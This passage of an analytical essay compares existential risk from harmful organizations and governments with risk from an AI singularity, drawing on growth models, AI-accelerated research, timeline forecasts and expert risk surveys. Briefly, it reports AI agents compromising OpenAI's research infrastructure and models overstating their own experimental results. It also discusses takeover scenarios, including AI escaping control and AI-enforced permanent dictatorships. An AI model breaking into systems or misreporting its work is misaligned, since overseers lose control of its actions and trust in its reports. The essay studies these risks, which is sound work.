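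The two systems are hard to tell apart at first, but their growth later diverges. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence takes about 46 units of time to rise from 1 to 100 and about 23 more to reach 1,000. With rising recalcitrance, the same two stages take about 145 and 923 units.

Benthall compares only two possibilities, but there are others. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, growth keeps speeding up without ever becoming exponential. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. The model also has no units, as Benthall acknowledges, so it's hard to know what steady growth would mean in practice. If each one-point gain in intelligence doubled the number of kinds of work a system could do, steady growth in intelligence would mean exponential growth in that number.

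The equation can describe systems other than computers. Benthall notes that Bostrom counts governments as possible intelligent systems but expects machines to have lower recalcitrance because of computers' physical properties. In these terms, the arguments about slow speech and staff who can't be copied are reasons to think that recalcitrance is high for organizations.

### Four limits on prediction

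Benthall then tries to show that R is high for machines too. Getting better at almost anything involves getting better at predicting, the argument goes, so if prediction is hard to improve there will be no explosion. Benthall models a predictor that uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H), called the prior, is how likely the predictor thought the hypothesis was before it saw the data, and P(H|D) is how likely it should think it afterward. Benthall finds four ways to do this better, each with its own limit:

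- **Accuracy.** Many programs only approximate the formula, so they could get closer to the right answer. None can do better than calculating it perfectly.
- **Speed.** A program can find quicker methods, but its hardware sets a maximum.
- **The prior.** A predictor that starts with better guesses will do better. But it can't improve those guesses intelligently without evidence, and anything it learns from evidence counts as data.
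- **Data.** Benthall sets no upper limit here. A system has to interact with the world to get better data, though, so how hard this is depends on its surroundings.

A limit on performance matters only to something near it. The speed of light, for example, doesn't constrain engineers designing a faster airplane. Benthall doesn't estimate how far existing programs are from a perfect calculation or from the best possible use of their hardware. If they could become a thousand times more efficient before reaching either limit, the limits would offer little reassurance.

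An isolated program with a fixed computer and a fixed set of data would eventually run out of ways to improve. An AI company, however, can buy more chips, collect more data and run more experiments. The organizations sbenthall described in 2012 made themselves smarter in the same ways. Benthall's analysis therefore suggests that an AI company has more room to improve than an isolated program does, at least until chips or useful data become hard to get.

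### What keeps organizations in check

The economist Robin Hanson also compares AI to organizations, but finds the comparison reassuring. He argues that most firms, cities and nations are more powerful and smarter than most individuals, yet people keep them largely under control and none has destroyed the world. People harmed by a company can sue it and its managers. Customers can go elsewhere, other people can shun it for breaking social norms, and rival political coalitions can turn governments against it. Outsiders can do all this without understanding the company's motives or approving its decisions in advance. Hanson expects much the same methods to work on AI. He thinks the rest of society can largely wait and deal with any wider problems as they come up, because the people who build a system lose most if they lose control of it.

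Hanson allows an important exception. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of a "local" explosion, in which a small team with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" makes a big discovery about how to design its AI. The improved AI helps the team make further discoveries, and within hours or months the team and its AI are more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Courts and competitors could do nothing about them, so people would have to make the system safe before the explosion started. Hanson thinks this unlikely. To expect it, one has to believe that a single team could outpace everyone else, including other teams with similar machines, and not just that machines will become very smart or that the world as a whole will speed up.

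Hanson is right that these checks restrain companies, but they work less well on states. A company answers to a stronger government, but a government that breaks its own laws may answer only to other governments. Hanson admits that the usual methods sometimes fail, and mentions wars and revolutions.

His exception may also be too narrow. If ten AI companies all sped up together, none would get far ahead and competition among them would continue. But judges, voters and regulators would still work at human speed, and a problem that used to take five years to develop might take two months. Hanson answers that people could use the friendlier AIs to help control the rest. That could work, but only if some of the AIs are reliably friendly by then.

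OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, describes a loss of control of the kind that Hanson expects developers to handle. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused one type of training for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI responded quickly and lost valuable research time as a result, as Hanson's argument would predict. But the agents had already broken in, and the response depended on people noticing.

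### AI research that speeds itself up

By late 2026, some companies were using AI to do what the critics of 2012 had said no organization could do without it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the second report with that main title, was published on November 18. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may be due to researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

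Using AI agents removes some of the handicaps of human staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. No company could hire and train people at that rate. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model.

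People still supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September. Researchers working on the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers also complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced sloppy work that needed close checking. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

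More work doesn't necessarily speed up progress proportionally. If agents did half of a laboratory's work instantly while people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI's September report similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time, and that computing power may also limit research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November report, says OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an index that combines many tests of ability. The research group Epoch AI, which created the index, puts the general trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 17 percent faster, a modest gain compared with the elevenfold increase in agents' working time.

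Anthropic seems to have sped up more. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the company from the inside, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes its conclusions. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) METR estimated that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. It found no strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that part.

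A doubling shows that the feedback is real, but not that it is explosive. In Benthall's model, the doubling is the growth rate at one moment, while an explosion depends on how that rate changes as the systems improve. If research became twice as fast and stayed at that speed, a year's progress would take six months, but research wouldn't speed up further. In an explosion, each gain in ability must speed up research enough for the next gain to come sooner. METR did not find strong diminishing returns, which makes this more plausible than it was when the only examples were issue trackers and Eclipse.

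AI models still seem to be weak at inventing new research methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the models' write-ups overstated their results. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are hard to interpret.

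Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. The best models scored 65 percent on average. In an earlier trial by an Epoch researcher, AI had failed every task. If AI does two-thirds of what good work requires, an organization still needs staff to find and fix the rest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap inside the AI companies. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that models should reliably complete tasks 33 times longer than those OpenAI's agents reliably complete in its own research.

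These results separate AI companies from other organizations. An oil company or a ministry can become more efficient by buying AI, but it doesn't build the AI it relies on to improve. A company that uses its models to build better models does build that AI, and if it were careless or had harmful aims, it would fall under both of the risks being compared. The evidence against explosive growth by ordinary means still holds for other organizations, so the risk they pose needs to be estimated separately.

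Hanson's local explosion would also require one company to leave the others behind. In Epoch AI's test of its own work, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, which suggests that neither company had left the other behind by October 2026. But both are released models, and AI companies keep stronger ones for internal use. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is clear only when those internal models are included, so outsiders might not see a growing lead.

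## How likely each danger is, and how soon

A nuclear war could start in any year, whereas a singularity would happen only once, if at all. People therefore tend to describe the danger from organizations as a chance per year, and the danger from a singularity as the chance that it goes badly if it happens. To compare the two, we have to convert both to the chance of an existential catastrophe over the same period.

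### Putting both dangers on one scale

The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose a singularity will arrive T years from now and carries a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe on arrival. Until then, organizations carry a constant annual hazard h, which is the chance that they cause an existential catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. Humanity survives one year with probability 1 − h and all T years with probability (1 − h)ᵀ. The risk from each danger is then:

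organizations: 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

singularity: 0.1 × (1 − h)ᵀ

The second line includes the chance of surviving for T years because a singularity can't destroy a civilization that organizations have already destroyed. The two risks are equal when (1 − h)ᵀ is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, so:

h = 1 − (1/1.1)^(1/T)

If the singularity is 30 years away, harmful organizations contribute as much risk as the singularity when their hazard is about 0.32 percent a year. If it is 5 years away, the two risks are equal when that hazard is about 1.9 percent a year. In both cases, each danger contributes a risk of about 9.1 percent.

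Shorter timelines therefore weaken the argument that organizations are the nearer threat, because it assumes they have a long time to do damage before any superintelligence appears. With only 5 years instead of 30, they must be six times as dangerous each year to pose the same total risk. Suppose someone had estimated the hazard from organizations at 0.32 percent a year and then learned that the singularity was 5 years away. At the same yearly hazard, the risk from organizations before the singularity would fall from 9.1 to 1.6 percent, while the risk from the singularity would rise slightly, to 9.8 percent.

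The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the singularity carries a 10 percent risk when it arrives. The table shows the annual hazard at which organizations would be as dangerous as the singularity, for three levels of that risk.

| Risk on arrival | Arrival in 5 years | Arrival in 12 years | Arrival in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.79% | 0.32% |
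| 50% | 7.8% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Someone who expects a singularity to go well almost certainly can accept very short timelines and still put organizations first.

### What the calculation leaves out

The assumption that harmful organizations pose a constant hazard is probably the least realistic. If AI makes governments and terrorists more dangerous as it improves, the hazard will rise in the years before the singularity. The risk from the singularity itself may also depend on when it arrives. A singularity in two years would probably be more dangerous than one in thirty because it would leave less time for safety research. This further weakens the case for putting organizations first.

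The model also assumes that the singularity will definitely come, and that organizations stop being a danger once it does. If it never comes, organizations have centuries in which to cause an existential catastrophe. If a government uses the machines to make its rule permanent after the singularity, the model has to include that in the singularity's 10 percent or leave it out. In the model, a smaller disaster can't change the singularity's date, but a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of advanced chips might delay it by years.

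There are few real estimates to replace the invented hazard, and most of them concern smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict global risks, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI passed certain tests, such as matching expert teams at solving laboratory problems in virology. These figures are close to the hazards in the illustration, but they are too high to use in the formula because they include epidemics that might kill only one person in 80,000. The hazard of an epidemic that killed everyone must be lower, and probably much lower.

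### Timelines in 2012 and in 2026

When sbenthall wrote at the end of 2012, 30 years was a fairly typical estimate. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from about that time, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner, who recalls that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years, and people with "long" timelines saw no sign of human-level AI within 30 years. Many people who are still said to have long timelines now expect it in 10 or 20 years.

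AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people moved much earlier after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date from a similar survey in 2022. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

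The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", updated its forecasts on November 10, 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, even if those humans were the best in the world. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters expected the first to arrive in 2027, and they gave the second a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the expected dates would be later if governments or companies were likely to impose one.

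METR's finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic influenced the group more than anything else. They calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its judgment about which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave the middle of 2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The range is fairly narrow, but several of the methods rely on data from one company and could all be wrong if that data is misleading.

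The same forecasters have changed their dates several times. A few years ago Daniel Kokotajlo, who usually expects the fastest progress of the group, gave a median of 2027 for AI that could replace nearly all remote workers. He later pushed that date back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Less than three months later, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Changing the forecast after such a surprise was sensible, but the surprise also shows that the model was wrong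 about something, and the group isn't yet sure what.

Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one skeptic thought METR's report was "missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. Even most people who fear an AI takeover expect it to be a few years away, not a few months. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Naam points out that the length of research tasks OpenAI's agents can reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the "AI 2027" scenario implied.

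A larger panel expects a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. To count as artificial general intelligence, a system would have to outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one in four chance of it by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

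That is a demanding standard, but so is being better than top experts at virtually everything, and different definitions can't explain a gap of more than 20 years. Part of the gap may exist because the panel answered six months before METR's report. Even then, the panel was somewhat underestimating progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. In May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

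### Ord's broad distribution

Ord argues that when so many informed people disagree, each of them should allow that the others may see more clearly, and so should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of picking a side. He forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, with a 10 percent chance that it arrives within 3 years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 100 years.

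Even people known for short timelines tend to give a wide range of dates. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top experts, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, but his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to after 2050, so someone who heard only the median would probably have thought he was much more certain than he was.

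In an interview recorded on July 2 (Wiblin 2026), Ord again gave 2038 as his median, though he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He expects a delay partly because a brilliant system might still lack experience. He compares it to an outstanding new graduate, whom nobody would make chief executive of Apple, and guesses that the gap between superintelligence and senior-level competence could be anything from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This is a good reason to expect the economy to change slowly, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait before AI becomes dangerous, since hacking or designing a weapon may require much less experience of that kind. The interview took place four months before METR's report, so his estimate doesn't take that evidence into account.

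The table applies the formula to these forecasts, again assuming a 10 percent risk on arrival. It treats each milestone as the singularity, although the milestones differ a good deal and the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably come somewhat before a singularity.

| Forecast | Median date | Years away at the time | Hazard at which organizations match the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, about 2012 | 2040–2050 | about 33 | 0.29% a year |
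| Grace and colleagues' respondents, 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 0.40% a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050 | 24 | 0.40% a year |
| Ord, 2026 | 2038 | 12 | 0.79% a year |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 | about 1 | 9.1% a year |

However, a single date is misleading for a distribution as wide as Ord's. As a crude approximation of his curve, suppose the singularity has a 30 percent chance of coming in 3 years, a 40 percent chance of coming in 12 and a 30 percent chance of coming in 100. Averaged over the three cases, the risk from organizations equals the risk from the singularity if the hazard from organizations is about 0.29 percent a year. That is well below the 0.79 percent in the table and about the same as in 2012. Roughly four-fifths of the risk from organizations comes from the case in which the singularity is a century away, because they then have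 much longer to act.

So the claim that organizations are the nearer threat is stronger under Ord's timelines than his median suggests, and two people who share that median could still disagree about the claim. But this defense assumes the hazard stays constant for a hundred years, which is hard to believe. It also does little to support the view that organizations will cause a catastrophe soon, since most of the risk it counts would come decades from now.

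### What people said when asked about both

Researchers have been asking experts to rate these dangers since at least 2008. In July of that year, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks used an informal questionnaire to give their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the medians.

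| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

Respondents thought war was far more likely than AI to kill a million or a billion people, but slightly less likely to cause extinction. They apparently expected an AI capable of killing a billion people to go on to kill everyone, whereas most wars would stop well short of that. The survey therefore supports one side of the 2012 argument on mass deaths and the other on extinction. But organizations would rank ahead of AI for extinction too if they were the ones using the nanotechnology weapons and releasing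 the engineered pandemic.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The questionnaire also omitted a totalitarian world government, which several respondents suggested adding and which is the main way an organization could cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett later surveyed people who worked on AI safety and governance about the different ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They wrote to 135 people, and 75 replied. Astral Codex Ten (2021), a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, introduced the results to a wider audience. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused such a catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was to have happened in each of five ways. In three of these, AI systems escaped human control. In the other two,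 people used AI to fight a war or deliberately misused it. The respondents were very uncertain, and no scenario clearly dominated. An estimate of "AI risk" from people like these can therefore include a good deal of risk from harmful organizations.

The most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains, the institute brought together superforecasters and experts on particular risks. The 169 participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

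| Event | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. For both outcomes, AI experts gave AI a higher probability than nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons, though each group was judging its own subject and may have been unusually worried about it. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 4 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe is about 0.05 percent a year, and their chance of extinction from nuclear weapons is about 0.001 percent a year. Both are far below the illustration's 0.32 percent. But the superforecasters'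 estimates for AI were also far below the illustration's 10 percent, and nuclear war is only one of the harms organizations might cause.

In a follow-up project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute had 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics discuss their differences for eight weeks. The discussions did little to bring the two groups together. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12 percent. Their forecasts of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, so at least part of their disagreement was about timing.

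We can't tell from their track records whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's questions settled by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups had thought AI was unlikely to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. If the superforecasters gave low figures for AI because they expected slow progress, that is some reason to distrust those figures. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it doesn't yet know whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. It hopes to find out as more questions are settled by 2030.

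In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, run by the research group AI Impacts, 1,345 AI researchers rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Seventy-three percent thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said this of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Only false information (86 percent) and the manipulation of public opinion scored higher. None of the five most worrying scenarios was about a machine pursuing goals of its own. But the question didn't separate how likely a scenario is from how bad it would be. High concern also doesn't mean that researchers expect extinction, since presumably few of those worried about false information thought it would end humanity.

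### Newer surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from late 2025 that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then answer again. The 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would have catastrophic results within five years if organizations and governments took no further precautions. The average estimate was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0 percent for the centralization of power and about 17 percent for misaligned AI. The margins of error are wide (12 to 25 percent for the centralization of power), so the study doesn't establish a clear order among these four risks.

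Eighteen percent over five years is nearly 4 percent a year, about twice the annual risk that organizations would need to pose, in the illustration, to match a singularity five years away. But Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A $100 billion loss is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, so the estimate doesn't show that organizations have passed that threshold. Their scale also grouped a permanent authoritarian regime with disasters that kill one million people, though they acknowledge that it may belong with those that kill over 100 million. The scale therefore probably makes ordinary losses look closer to an existential catastrophe than they are, and also understates how bad a permanent authoritarian regime would be.

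The closest successor to the 2022 tournament uses a stricter definition. In May and June 2026, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked its panel about events that would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. It asked for separate answers for a world in which AI remained a capable assistant and one in which, by 2030, it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe was:

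| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent. The institute calculated that the median share of total risk experts attributed to AI was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30 percent with slow progress. The ranking of the two dangers thus seems to depend on timelines, much as it does in the illustration, although here the size of the AI risk changes as well as the time organizations have.

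The institute also asked about governments. Of the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, classes China and Russia as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw roughly a 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the expected number of authoritarian countries among the ten stayed at about two. This is some evidence that experts expect AI to make governments more repressive. But countries have recovered from dictatorship many times, and the institute did not ask the panel how likely it was that these countries would fail to recover.

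### Answers that depend on the question and the sample

Small differences in wording can change these numbers considerably. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked others for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The forecast date for full automation was 2047 when the question was about "tasks" and 2116 when it was about "occupations". In a related study of college graduates, estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking, with much lower estimates when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

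Estimates depend just as much on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a Harvard audience answered nearly the same question to which AI researchers had given a median answer of 5 percent. Before the event began, the audience's median was in the 40 to 60 percent range. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. Selection can also lower the estimates, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

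Overlapping categories are probably the worst problem in comparing harmful organizations with a singularity. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. It belongs under weapons, because a person is using it to do harm, and also under dangerous capabilities, which covers misuse, misalignment and accidents. Adding the estimates for the two categories would count the same deaths twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a similar difficulty in 2026. Some experts attributed most catastrophic risk to AI because they could hardly imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part. On that view, a nuclear war between two governments that relied on AI for targeting might count as an AI catastrophe. Other experts treated such dangers as largely separate from AI.

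People who argue about AI risk often disagree about where the danger comes from before they estimate how likely it is. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes the reasoning of people who have debated the subject publicly. Eight speakers argued that AI has no will of its own, so any danger to civilization must come from the people who use it. Seven argued that a few organizations or states with powerful AI could bring whole populations under permanent control. If a survey asked all fifteen to estimate the risk "from AI", some who were worried about organizations might give high numbers, while others with the same worry might give low ones because they didn't think of it as a risk from AI.

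## How bad each outcome would be

Sbenthall granted in 2012 that a rogue AI could kill everybody while a dominant organization would spare some people, but thought that only people with no stake in present power struggles would make preventing human extinction their top priority. This helps explain why a member of a persecuted minority might fight a brutal government before worrying about AI. It doesn't show that the government is worse, since human extinction would kill people with a stake in those struggles too.

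### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two steps is bigger. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit expected most people to think the step from peace to the first war is bigger, but he believed the step from that war to extinction is very much bigger.

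Parfit's reason was how long humanity might last. The Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and their descendants could live through the rest of that history. Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about the total amount of happiness, most of which would lie in the future. Others care about science, art and progress toward a just world, where the greatest achievements are probably still to come.

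This comparison explains why many longtermists, who judge important decisions mainly by their effects on the far future, concentrate on extinction. Bostrom once conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. By that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, a state's murder of a hundred million people could matter less than a small chance that a machine would kill everyone.

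The argument depends heavily on the assumption that survivors of the smaller war would recover. If they had only a 50 percent chance of rebuilding, the war that killed 99 percent of people would already destroy half of humanity's future in expectation.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think, using a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people instead of 99. Among British participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, only 23 percent thought the difference between the catastrophe and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the catastrophe. The share was 50 percent in a group asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77 percent in a group told that survivors would go on to a very long future, better than today in every way. Much of the disagreement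 with Parfit therefore seems to come from people not thinking about the future, or not expecting it to be especially good.

Even people who think extinction would be terrible often put other problems first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to reach 30 percent before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 percent. Americans ranking eight goals placed preventing extinction below improving healthcare, education, and law and order, and below reducing poverty and homelessness. In a separate experiment, the researchers persuaded people to lower the probability they required, but this didn't change how they ranked extinction against other problems. Sbenthall's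 attitude is evidently common, but that is little reason to think it is right.

### Survival under permanent rule

In Schubert and colleagues' experiment, people were most likely to agree with Parfit when they expected survivors to have a wonderful future. Under a permanent dictatorship, survivors' future might be miserable. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, counts a stable global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe if the world never escapes from it. The same is true if a misaligned superintelligence takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves human beings much as people conserve giant pandas. A death toll would not measure what is lost in either case.

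Past dictators could not make their political programs outlast them, but according to *Beyond Existential Risk*, advanced AI could remove this limit. A ruler could have an AI system enforce a constitution. The system could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare later versions with the original to check that its goals had not drifted.

Space settlement might also make a regime permanent. Stars are so far apart that a group holding a star system could perhaps defend it against a much richer attacker, in which case whoever arrived first might keep it forever. This is much more speculative, since nobody knows what weapons either side would have.

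A regime needn't have these technologies when it takes power. In one of the paper's examples, a dictator secures power for ten years and uses that time to find a way to rule for another twenty. During those twenty years, advanced AI arrives and makes the dictatorship permanent. A ten-year Reich, which Bostrom classed as endurable, could therefore become permanent if it came just before such a technology.

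During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red" or dead. According to McMahan (1986), someone who preferred Soviet domination to death could favor a policy that made nuclear war less likely but Soviet domination more likely, as long as the probability of domination did not rise by much more than the probability of war fell. The Soviet Union collapsed five years later. Anyone who chose "red" in the 1980s could hope to outlive the regime, or at least expect their grandchildren to. If the regime were permanent, the choice would be harder, and a regime that made most lives worse than no life would be worse than extinction.

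### Davidson on human and AI takeover

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note by Davidson (2025), compares how bad it would be if AI systems took permanent control of the world with how bad it would be if one person or a small group used AI to do so. Davidson leans toward thinking the human takeover would be worse, though he describes the note as rough and its conclusions as tentative.

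Davidson finds current AI models more patient, honest and selfless than people, and thinks this is because the two were shaped differently. Evolution favored people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still rewards this. Developers reward models for being helpful and kind, and can monitor them far more closely than anyone can monitor a growing child.

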